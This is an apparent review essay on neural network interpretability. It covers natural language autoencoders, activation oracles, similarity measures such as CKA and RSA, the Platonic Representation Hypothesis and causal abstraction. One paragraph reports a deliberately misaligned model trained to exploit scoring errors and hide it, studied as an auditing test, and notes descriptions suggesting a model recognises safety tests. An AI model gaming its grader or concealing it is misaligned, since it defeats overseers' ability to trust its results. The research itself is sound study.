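Even a property that a network computes perfectly may be hard to notice in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by one linear property and one complicated nonlinear property. It classified new inputs by both properties without error. In the layer before the output, the linear property accounted for over half of the variation in the activations, and the nonlinear one for about 5 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the directions of greatest variation would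 probably miss the nonlinear property.

A network can represent a nonlinear property in several ways. To compute the exclusive-or of two cells, x and y, one pair of units could detect "only x is dark" and "only y is dark", while another pair could detect "at least one is dark" and "both are dark". A linear probe can read exclusive-or from either pair. But the first pair merges the two cases in which the cells match, and the second merges the two cases in which they differ. Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so neither can be translated into the other.

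### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method for translating a hidden state into a few short paragraphs of English. The method uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, takes in a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector without seeing the original. The researchers first train both models on summaries of the text that led to each hidden state. They then reward the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor turns into a vector close to the original.

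The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 if it makes no error. The final figure was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Translating the list of numbers into sentences therefore loses part of the variation, so the two formats are not informationally equivalent here. Some of the recovered variation may also come from the reconstructor rather than the sentences, because the reconstructor is itself a large language model and has learned which hidden states are typical.

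In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. Another language model, which saw only the autoencoders' descriptions, correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about features of the source texts such as topic, sentiment and grammar. It also picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Yet 76 to 93 per cent of the individual claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For example, one text stated that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave several wrong names.

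When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their own models stayed roughly constant. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, which are more often right than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

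The training can reward false statements because it never checks whether a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence may contain enough information to identify a hidden state and still describe it wrongly. In the same way, Paul Revere and his accomplice could have agreed that "the harvest was good" meant the troops were coming by sea. The sentence would have identified the route whether or not the harvest was good.

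Dingeto observed such codes in a simulation where the true content of every hidden state was known. In all five runs of the standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A reconstructor that had not trained with the same verbaliser relied on that wording much less, so the wording was largely a private convention between the two models trained together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their models by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence that it depends mainly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

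The meaning recovered by decoding seems to be mostly general, however. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of hidden states in the model Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test misses some of them. Dingeto also found that probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, and concludes that the specifics are largely absent from the hidden state. If the injectivity theorem applies, "absent" is too strong. The probes show that the specifics are hard to extract, and the model's own output layer picked up some of them.

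Lek and colleagues identify another weakness of the reward. Suppose a hidden state is a vector of length 1 that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" halves the possibilities, so it provides one bit of information. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The reconstructor's lowest possible average squared error is therefore the same with or without the description, and the verbaliser earns no extra reward for writing it. Lek and colleagues instead reward descriptions that help a model remove noise from a hidden state. A noisy vector may leave "right" and "up" almost equally likely, and "horizontal" then rules out "up". With this reward, the descriptions stayed nearly as useful and unsupported claims increased less.

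### Reading the activations or restating the prompt

A researcher may learn nothing new from an accurate description of a hidden state, because a verbaliser could reconstruct the prompt from the hidden state (text inversion) and then describe the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two earlier methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method, which trains a language model to answer questions about hidden states, answered 64 per cent correctly for a Llama model and 61 per cent for a Ministral model. The same language models scored 64 and 68 per cent when given only the text of the prompt. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the prompts from the Llama model's hidden states and had a model answer from the reconstructions. It did about as well as the trained method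 on most types of question.

Questions like these can't show that a description draws on the model's own processing. For a fixed model, the prompt determines the hidden state, so the hidden state carries no information that the prompt lacks. It can only make some of the prompt's information easier to extract. But if the domain is pairs of a model and a prompt, hidden states can also carry information about the model. A better test therefore keeps the prompt the same and changes the model.

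Li and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented people, with invented foods, sports and other attributes, and asked the verbalisers about those people. Both methods scored zero. After the researchers taught the verbalisers the same kind of facts, the scores rose to between 15 and 47 per cent, depending on the method and the attribute. But the scores were about as high when the verbaliser had learned the facts and the model under study had not, so the verbaliser was apparently answering from its own knowledge.

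Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Activation Oracles* by training on about a million examples of more varied tasks. Their oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In a similar test with invented people, the prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had never learned the facts. For three open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent before training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 35 per cent. These scores are low, but the extra correct answers can't have come from the prompt or from facts the oracle already knew.

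*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, using three copies of one model that had each learned to conceal a different word. The researchers gave all three copies the same text and used a verbaliser trained only on the original model. The verbaliser produced a different answer for each copy. Text inversion can't explain the differences, because the text was the same for all three.

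Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test on a deliberately misaligned model is harder to interpret. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The descriptions of its hidden states often mentioned these errors, and sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about them. This helped auditors find the cause of the model's behaviour. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so the information about the study may have come from the verbaliser's own parameters. A verbaliser that started from the unaltered model would be a better control.

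Another approach is to ask questions that are hard to answer from the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The oracle then had to answer them from activations in the first part. Training on such questions, along with other changes, raised the oracles' score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. In one test, an earlier oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activations and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. The model under study scored lower than 2.10 when it read the full text. This suggests that the activations made the reason easier to extract, although the text also determined it.

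These oracles still make many false claims. When Bauer and colleagues asked one for the word that a model was concealing, 46.6 per cent of its answers were right. They also asked ten times in each case and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. This left answers in 19.4 per cent of cases, and 94.3 per cent of those were right. Further training on narrow tasks never made the oracles better than simple linear probes.

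A description of a model's hidden states can depend on the model's processing and still mislabel what those states represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states mention being tested more often during safety tests than in real use, and generally less often when the test prompts are more realistic. They conclude that the method can detect a belief the model doesn't express. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the hidden states represented only how artificial the prompt was. Changing the hidden states can show whether they affect behaviour. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed them by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description, the model's rhyme changed about half the time. But a state that represented how artificial the prompt was could also affect behaviour, so such an effect would not by itself show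 that the model believed it was being tested.

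## When two neural networks have the same representation

If the injectivity theorem applies to two language models, each model's hidden states determine the prompt, so for any finite set of prompts, a one-to-one table can translate one model's hidden states into the other's. The two models are then informationally equivalent, but so are two models with random parameters. Researchers who say that two networks have the same representation therefore mean something stronger. They usually support the claim with a score for how similar the activations are, and the meaning of a high score depends on which differences don't affect the score.

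### One function, three hidden layers

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit copies x₁, the second copies x₂, and the output adds the two activations. If we multiply the first hidden unit's activation by 10 and its output weight by 0.1, the output is still x₁ + x₂, but the distances between hidden activations change. In the original network, the hidden activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each at a distance of 1 from those for (0, 0), and 1.41 from each other. In the rescaled network, they are at distances of 10 and 1 from those for (0, 0), and 10.05 from each other.

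A hidden layer that carries less information can support the same function. In a summing network, the first hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, the second is always 0, and the output copies the first. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore produce the same hidden state. All three networks compute the same function, but only the original and rescaled hidden layers are informationally equivalent.

### What similarity measures ignore

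Anyone who chooses a similarity measure also chooses which of these differences to ignore. Four measures are common:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, lists the distance between every pair of hidden states in each network, and correlates the two lists.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each network's average hidden state, multiplies every pair of hidden states together to get a table of products, and compares the two tables.
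- For the Procrustes distance, a researcher centres both sets of hidden states, scales them to the same overall size, and rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance is the mismatch that remains.
- Linear regression predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units. The score, R², is the share of the variance that it predicts.

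The table gives their values for the three adding networks, calculated from the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). RSA here uses straight-line distances and the ordinary correlation coefficient, and the Procrustes values are squared distances.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Original and rescaled | Original and summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (1 is perfect) | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling, a constant added to every distance | 0.50 | −1 |
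| CKA (1 is perfect) | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Procrustes (0 is perfect, 2 is worst) | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | 0.33 | 1 |
| Linear regression (1 is perfect) | any invertible linear change of the predicting layer, and shift | 1 in both directions | 1 from original to summing, 0.25 in reverse |

The scores also depend on which inputs we choose. Adding (1, 1) to the list raises the RSA score between the original and summing networks from −1 to 0.

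Only linear regression treats the original and rescaled layers as the same. Whether they should count as the same depends on what reads the layer. A linear probe can extract the same properties from both, because its weights can undo the rescaling. But a process that assigns each new input to the nearest stored example may give different answers. If the stored examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input (0.4, 0) is closer to (1, 0) in the original layer and to (0, 1) in the rescaled one.

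If linear regression perfectly predicts each layer from the other on every input, a linear map translates each layer into the other. This is a stronger condition than informational equivalence, which allows any one-to-one recoding. A perfect CKA or Procrustes score is stronger still, because it requires all distances in one layer to be proportional to those in the other.

None of these scores establishes concrete equivalence. The layer that turned two cells, x and y, into x + y and x − y is a reflected and uniformly enlarged version of a layer that copies x and y, so all four measures give the two layers a perfect score. Yet only the copying layer has a separate unit for each cell. The scores also don't test whether later layers perform the same operations on the two representations.

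A perfect score on representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in one network with those in another, doesn't guarantee even informational equivalence. Suppose one network represents two inputs identically and places a third at a distance of 1 from both, so the three distances are 0, 1 and 1. If the corresponding distances in another network are 1, 2 and 2, the correlation is perfect, but only the second network distinguishes the first two inputs.

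Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order the criteria for having the same representation by strength. The strongest requires two networks to have the same distances between inputs. The next allows the distances to differ by a common factor, and the one after that by a factor and a constant. A still weaker criterion requires only the same order of distances, and the weakest only the same nearest neighbours for each input. Two networks can meet one of these criteria and fail every stronger one.

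### When function and representation come apart

The rescaled network is one of infinitely many variants. In any two-layer linear network, one can apply an invertible linear map to the hidden layer and undo it in the output weights. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the ways such a network can fit its training data as well as possible. One of their networks learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They could choose its weights so that the items' hidden states formed the shape of an elephant while its output remained correct.

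Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution, two of which allow almost any similarities between hidden states. In one of these, the weights only have to fit the data. In the other, they must also make the overall input–output map as small as possible. The remaining two types minimise either the squared weights, or the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights. In both, the training data fix the similarities between hidden states, leaving only rotations and reflections free. The summing network is close to the type with the smallest weights, since its squared weights add up to 3 and the minimum is about 2.8. The squared weights of the original network add up to 4, and those of the rescaled network to 102.

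Braun and colleagues let networks drift through solutions of each of these types and compared their hidden layers. Regression scores depended more on the types than on whether two networks computed the same function. They were lowest when a network with fixed similarities was used to predict a flexible one, just as the summing layer predicts only a quarter of the variance in the original. Even when two networks computed the same function, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably if flexible solutions were involved, and were steady but imperfect between the two fixed types.

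Networks so often develop representations that reflect the structure of their task, but Braun and colleagues show that, in two-layer linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs requires them to. The three adding networks illustrate this, because they give the same output for every input, noisy or not. They differ in how well they tolerate noise in their weights. If every weight receives independent noise with a small variance σ², the expected squared error over the three inputs is about 4σ² for the summing network, 6σ² for the original and 103σ² for the rescaled one. The rescaled network does worst mainly because an activation of 10 multiplies any error in its output weight.

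Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the class it assigned to any training image. Other changes, such as adding units whose activity no other unit uses, preserved the network's output exactly and could also keep RSA from detecting the task's structure. Several of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

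More training data doesn't necessarily make representations agree. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and compared separate runs. Without constraints on the weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met their CKA criterion at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did with unlimited data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples. Results were more mixed for networks that classified images, and several of the researchers' predictions failed. For example, with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed on nearest neighbours.

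### Equal performance, unequal shares of the activations

The two inputs of the rescaled network contribute equally to the sum, but the first accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in the hidden layer. Ordinary training can produce a similar imbalance. In the small network that learned an easy linear property and a hard nonlinear one equally well, for example, the easy one accounted for about ten times as much of the variance.

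In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) study a network that receives 32 binary inputs. It has one output for an easy property, the value of one input, and a separate output for a hard property, whether an odd number of four other inputs are on. The remaining inputs are irrelevant. Because each property has its own output, both have the same role once the network has computed them.

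The network learns the easy property almost at once, which might explain why it dominates. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on the hard property first, which narrowed the gap between the two properties but didn't close it. Another reason for the gap is that a network can represent a nonlinear property, such as exclusive-or, in several non-equivalent ways. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard property first and also counted variance from combinations of its four inputs.

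Other details of training also affect how much variance a property takes up. A property that was present in 10 per cent of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one that was present in half. In transformers, properties that the model had to report earlier in its output generally took up more. The bias can also reverse. Ordinary convolutional networks, which classify images, represented an object's colour, the easiest property to learn, most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, favoured shape when the image contained one object, but colour and texture over shape when it contained three.

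A property can be important to a network even if it accounts for a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the hidden states predicted for inputs with and without the hard property. By adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference, they could reverse the network's answer about the hard property for every test input without affecting its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller change than reversing its answers about the easy property. But when they kept only the two directions of greatest variation in the hidden layer, the network still identified the easy property perfectly, while its answers about the hard one fell to chance. Those answers stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

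This imbalance can make RSA comparisons misleading. In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues report that a network that computed both properties looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks that computed only the hard property did not look particularly similar even to each other. An RSA score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether two networks compute the same things.

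The imbalance is still a difference in format, because it affects what other systems learn from the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states, using a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both properties were strong predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### Whether models converge on one representation

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence comes from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, the researchers found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs were on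 both lists. The average overlap increases with the language model's capability, but it is still small. It is about 13.5 per cent for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, where chance is about 1 per cent.

Larger models can also look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that unrelated hidden states get higher CKA scores when they have more dimensions. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions to measure how high the best score would be by chance, and corrected the real scores accordingly. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the Procrustes distance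 fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a trend. The level of CKA that arises by chance varies between layers, and the layers with the highest chance level need not be the ones that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the best score changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared models at their middle or last layer, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families studied. Convergence on distances therefore remains an open question. Such trends are also fragile because they can depend on how the activations are scaled. For the BLOOMZ models at middle depth, another common scaling method reversed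 the trends for both CKA and shared neighbours.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that models agree on more than local neighbours. They connected the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins them all. More capable models shared more links, even after correction for chance, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. This seems to extend convergence from small neighbourhoods to the arrangement of the whole set, but the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but larger models have not been shown to agree on them more.

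The measured overlap also depends on the size of the comparison set. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024, and the overlap for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. In a small set, the nearest neighbour in both models may be the same picture of a car because there is no better match. In a large set, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

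Some decline is expected, because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together, so matching them requires finer distinctions. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, the overlap remained stable. But set size doesn't fully explain the decline, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours in the larger sets. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The trend towards greater agreement also levelled off for recent language models when the researchers measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

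These results are evidence that the networks agree on a coarse relation between inputs, roughly whether they belong to the same broad category. They don't establish informational equivalence, and we shouldn't expect it for short captions, since many different photographs fit the same caption. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without an account of what gives the activations their content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation.

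### Translation without paired examples

The best evidence for a closer match comes from models that all process text. A text-embedding model assigns each text a single vector, its embedding, which search engines use to find similar texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between the embeddings of two such models without showing it any text's embedding in both. It had a million embeddings from each model, all from different texts. The training rewarded the translator for meeting three conditions:

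- a second network could not distinguish translated embeddings from real ones;
- translating an embedding into the other model's format and back returned the original;
- the similarities between embeddings stayed the same after translation.

The researchers then translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the closest match among 8,192 real embeddings from the other model. The closest match belonged to the right text 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. Some of these successes are little evidence that the translation works, because embeddings from models built on the same base network already matched almost perfectly without it. For models with different base networks, untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

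A translator that learns from pairs could contain much of the information itself, like the table that converts ranks to heights. This one was trained without pairs, so its success is good evidence that the models share much of their similarity structure. But the match isn't universal. Accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent on medical records, which differed greatly from the training texts, and from 0 to 72 per cent for translations to or from CLIP, a model that had also learned from images. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs.

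For ordinary English text, the result therefore supports approximate translation between embeddings with many similarities. It doesn't support concrete equivalence, because two models can represent the same text with completely different numbers. It doesn't fully establish informational equivalence either, because a translation can identify the right text and still lose much of what the original embedding recorded. Picking one text out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits, and an embedding of 768 numbers can hold far more.

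## Matching a neural network to an algorithm

A translation between two models' embeddings compares their states, but not the operations the models perform on those states. To study the operations, researchers can compare a network with an algorithm whose steps they have written down. For example, a program can add three numbers a, b and c by starting with a and b, which gives (a + b) + c, or with b and c, which gives a + (b + c). These algorithms are only weakly equivalent, because they always give the same total but reach it through different intermediate results. They therefore lead to different predictions about what happens if someone changes an intermediate result.

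### A homomorphism that respects interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses such predictions to test whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network. Causal abstraction requires a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states that preserves the effects of interventions, which set part of a system to a chosen value and let the rest run as usual.

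Suppose a, b and c are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so there are 1,000 possible inputs. The intermediate sum a + b can take only 19 values, from 2 to 20. A mapping to the algorithm (a + b) + c therefore has to sort the activation states for 1,000 inputs into 19 groups. For example, the states for (4, 4, 1) and (5, 3, 2) belong together, because a + b is 8 in both.

Any homomorphism may merge states in this way, but causal abstraction adds a condition. Let N be the network, A the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. If τ maps network states to algorithm states, and ω maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, then for every input x,

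τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_ω(i)(x)

Here Nᵢ(x) is the state the network reaches on input x under intervention i. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm. The states for (4, 4, 1) and (5, 3, 2) must therefore have the same effect when someone copies the relevant activations into another run.

Copying activations in this way is called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, replaces those activations with the recorded ones, and lets the network finish. The table shows the predicted outputs for the base input (1, 2, 3).

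| Source input | Prediction of (a + b) + c | Prediction of a + (b + c) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 1) | 8 + 3 = 11 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| (4, 4, 2) | 8 + 3 = 11 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

With the source (4, 4, 1), an output of 11 supports (a + b) + c. An output of 6 fits a + (b + c), but 6 is also the total of the base input, so the copied activations may simply have had no effect. The source (4, 4, 2) removes this ambiguity because a + (b + c) would then give 7. The source (4, 5, 6), which Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate the method, can't distinguish the two algorithms because both give 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

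Replacing neurons' activations with those from another run is more informative than setting them to zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Replacing them with activations from other capital questions had almost no effect, because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model depended on the neurons, but they showed no sign of holding information about a particular city.

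### Finding the relevant activations

Researchers rarely know in advance which activations hold an intermediate result. Geiger and colleagues searched through groups of neurons, but the neurons that encode an intermediate result may all encode other information too. Suppose a network has two hidden units, u = a + b + c and v = a + b − c, and outputs u. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives u = 6 and v = 0, and the source input (4, 4, 1) gives u = 9 and v = 7. In the algorithm (a + b) + c, replacing the base's a + b with the source's gives 8 + 3 = 11. In the network, copying u from the source gives 9 and copying v leaves the output at 6, so neither unit matches the algorithm's a + b.

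The sum a + b is still present in u and v, because it equals (u + v)/2. Similarly, c equals (u − v)/2. In the coordinates (a + b, c), the base is (3, 3) and the source is (8, 1). Replacing the base's a + b with the source's gives (8, 3), which corresponds to u = 11 and v = 5, so the output is 11. Apart from scale, the change of coordinates amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. It learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the activation space. If h_b and h_s are the hidden states for the base and the source, the network continues from

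h = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

This replaces the part of the base state that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The search keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts R to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) applied this search to GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (a, b and c) without error. The search could locate a, b and c separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, a + b matched only partly, but better than b + c or a + c, probably because the hidden state for b can depend on a but not on c. An algorithm with the total as its only intermediate result matched perfectly at every layer, but this is uninformative because copying the total just replaces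 the base's answer with the source's.

A match of, say, 70 per cent is hard to interpret. The algorithm could be right for most inputs, or it could be a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different inputs to different algorithms. On a logic task with 64 inputs, no single algorithm matched the network perfectly on more than about half of the inputs, but one combination did on 75 per cent. However, assigning inputs to algorithms by how well they match also gives researchers more freedom to fit the data.

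### What it takes to implement a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a network or a brain to implement a computation. Under its principle "No Computation without Abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if two steps lead from the system to the algorithm. The first, translation, redescribes the system's variables through a one-to-one mapping, for example from u and v to a + b and c. The second assigns a separate group of the new variables to each variable of the algorithm and ignores distinctions within each group.

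Their main example is a task from research on reasoning in children and animals. A participant sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the two pairs have the same relation ("same" or "different"). An obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. A network could compare two numbers using two units. One unit represents the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, the other represents the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and each is 0 otherwise. The numbers are the same exactly when the two units are equal, so the mapping merges all states with unequal units into "different".

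This account also gives the intermediate states content. Once we know what the inputs and outputs represent, we can say that a state represents whether the faces are the same if it carries that information, the network uses the information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the faces. An experimenter can demonstrate misrepresentation by setting the state to "different" when the faces are the same, which makes the network give the wrong answer.

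The principle also covers some systems that don't seem to follow the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which one part compares the shapes, but nothing uses the result. Another part works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part compares the faces, but the faces match exactly when the comparison of the shapes agrees with the final answer. A one-to-one translation therefore turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm. But the corresponding interventions are odd. To set the comparison of the shapes to "different", an experimenter has to overwrite a stored value and also replace the rule for the final answer with "say yes if the faces differ".

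### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such translations are almost always available. If the translation may be any one-to-one mapping, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under five conditions:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- different inputs have different hidden states in every layer;
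- in every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right output for every input.

The theorem concerns interventions that copy values from other runs. The adding network shows how the proof works. Each hidden state determines the input, so a one-to-one mapping can recode the state as the sum a + b and a remainder that identifies the whole input. Copying the sum from (4, 4, 1) into the run for (1, 2, 3) then creates the pair "8, with the remainder for (1, 2, 3)". The 1,000 remainders and 19 sums make 19,000 possible pairs, but only 1,000 occur when the network runs normally. A researcher can choose how the mapping translates the other 18,000 back into activations, giving this pair a state that leads to 11 and every other pair a suitable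 state. The proof builds the mapping in this way, layer by layer.

The same procedure works for a + (b + c). In both cases the mapping itself contains the algorithm's predictions, just as a table that converts ranks to centimetres contains the heights. If any mapping is allowed, a match is inevitable, as in Newman's objection.

Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings of increasing complexity. In a small network that had learned a version of the same–different task, rotations matched the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. More complex, nonlinear mappings matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers depended on restricting the mappings to rotations. In a network with random parameters, the most complex mapping still reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

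They then studied the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the person who isn't giving. Nonlinear mappings matched it perfectly to models with random parameters, and could also match it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. A random network can't pick the right name, so the mapping must have supplied much of the computation.

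One algorithm for the same–different task copies the first input and then computes the answer. Every mapping to this algorithm failed, with an accuracy of around 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited size of their mappings, since the theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists but not that training will find it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are less troubled by the theorem. They hold that a good causal explanation identifies ways to control a system, and the proof shows how to do so. If the only aim is to explain one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, they are inclined to treat their principle as sufficient for implementation as well as necessary. But they accept that some of the required interventions may be too complex to carry out, and that people usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs.

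### Allowing only linear mappings

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a complex mapping matched the model to the algorithm at every stage of training, while the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model's performance improved. The restriction therefore helps distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that hasn't.

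It would also exclude any result that a network stores nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an example in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. The networks had to repeat a sequence of symbols. They encoded each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. If a symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so replacing the activations along that line would have changed both.

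In other cases, whether researchers find a linear representation depends on how they describe the variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues found a nonlinear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by classifying the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, as of 2025 there was no known example of a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. But researchers who search only with linear mappings are unlikely to find one.

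Linear mappings can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers the absurd hypothesis that a subject's gender determines whether an English verb is singular or plural. Suppose one hidden unit, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but no later unit uses it. Another unit, n, is −1 for both subjects. The verb is made plural if n is positive and singular if n is negative.

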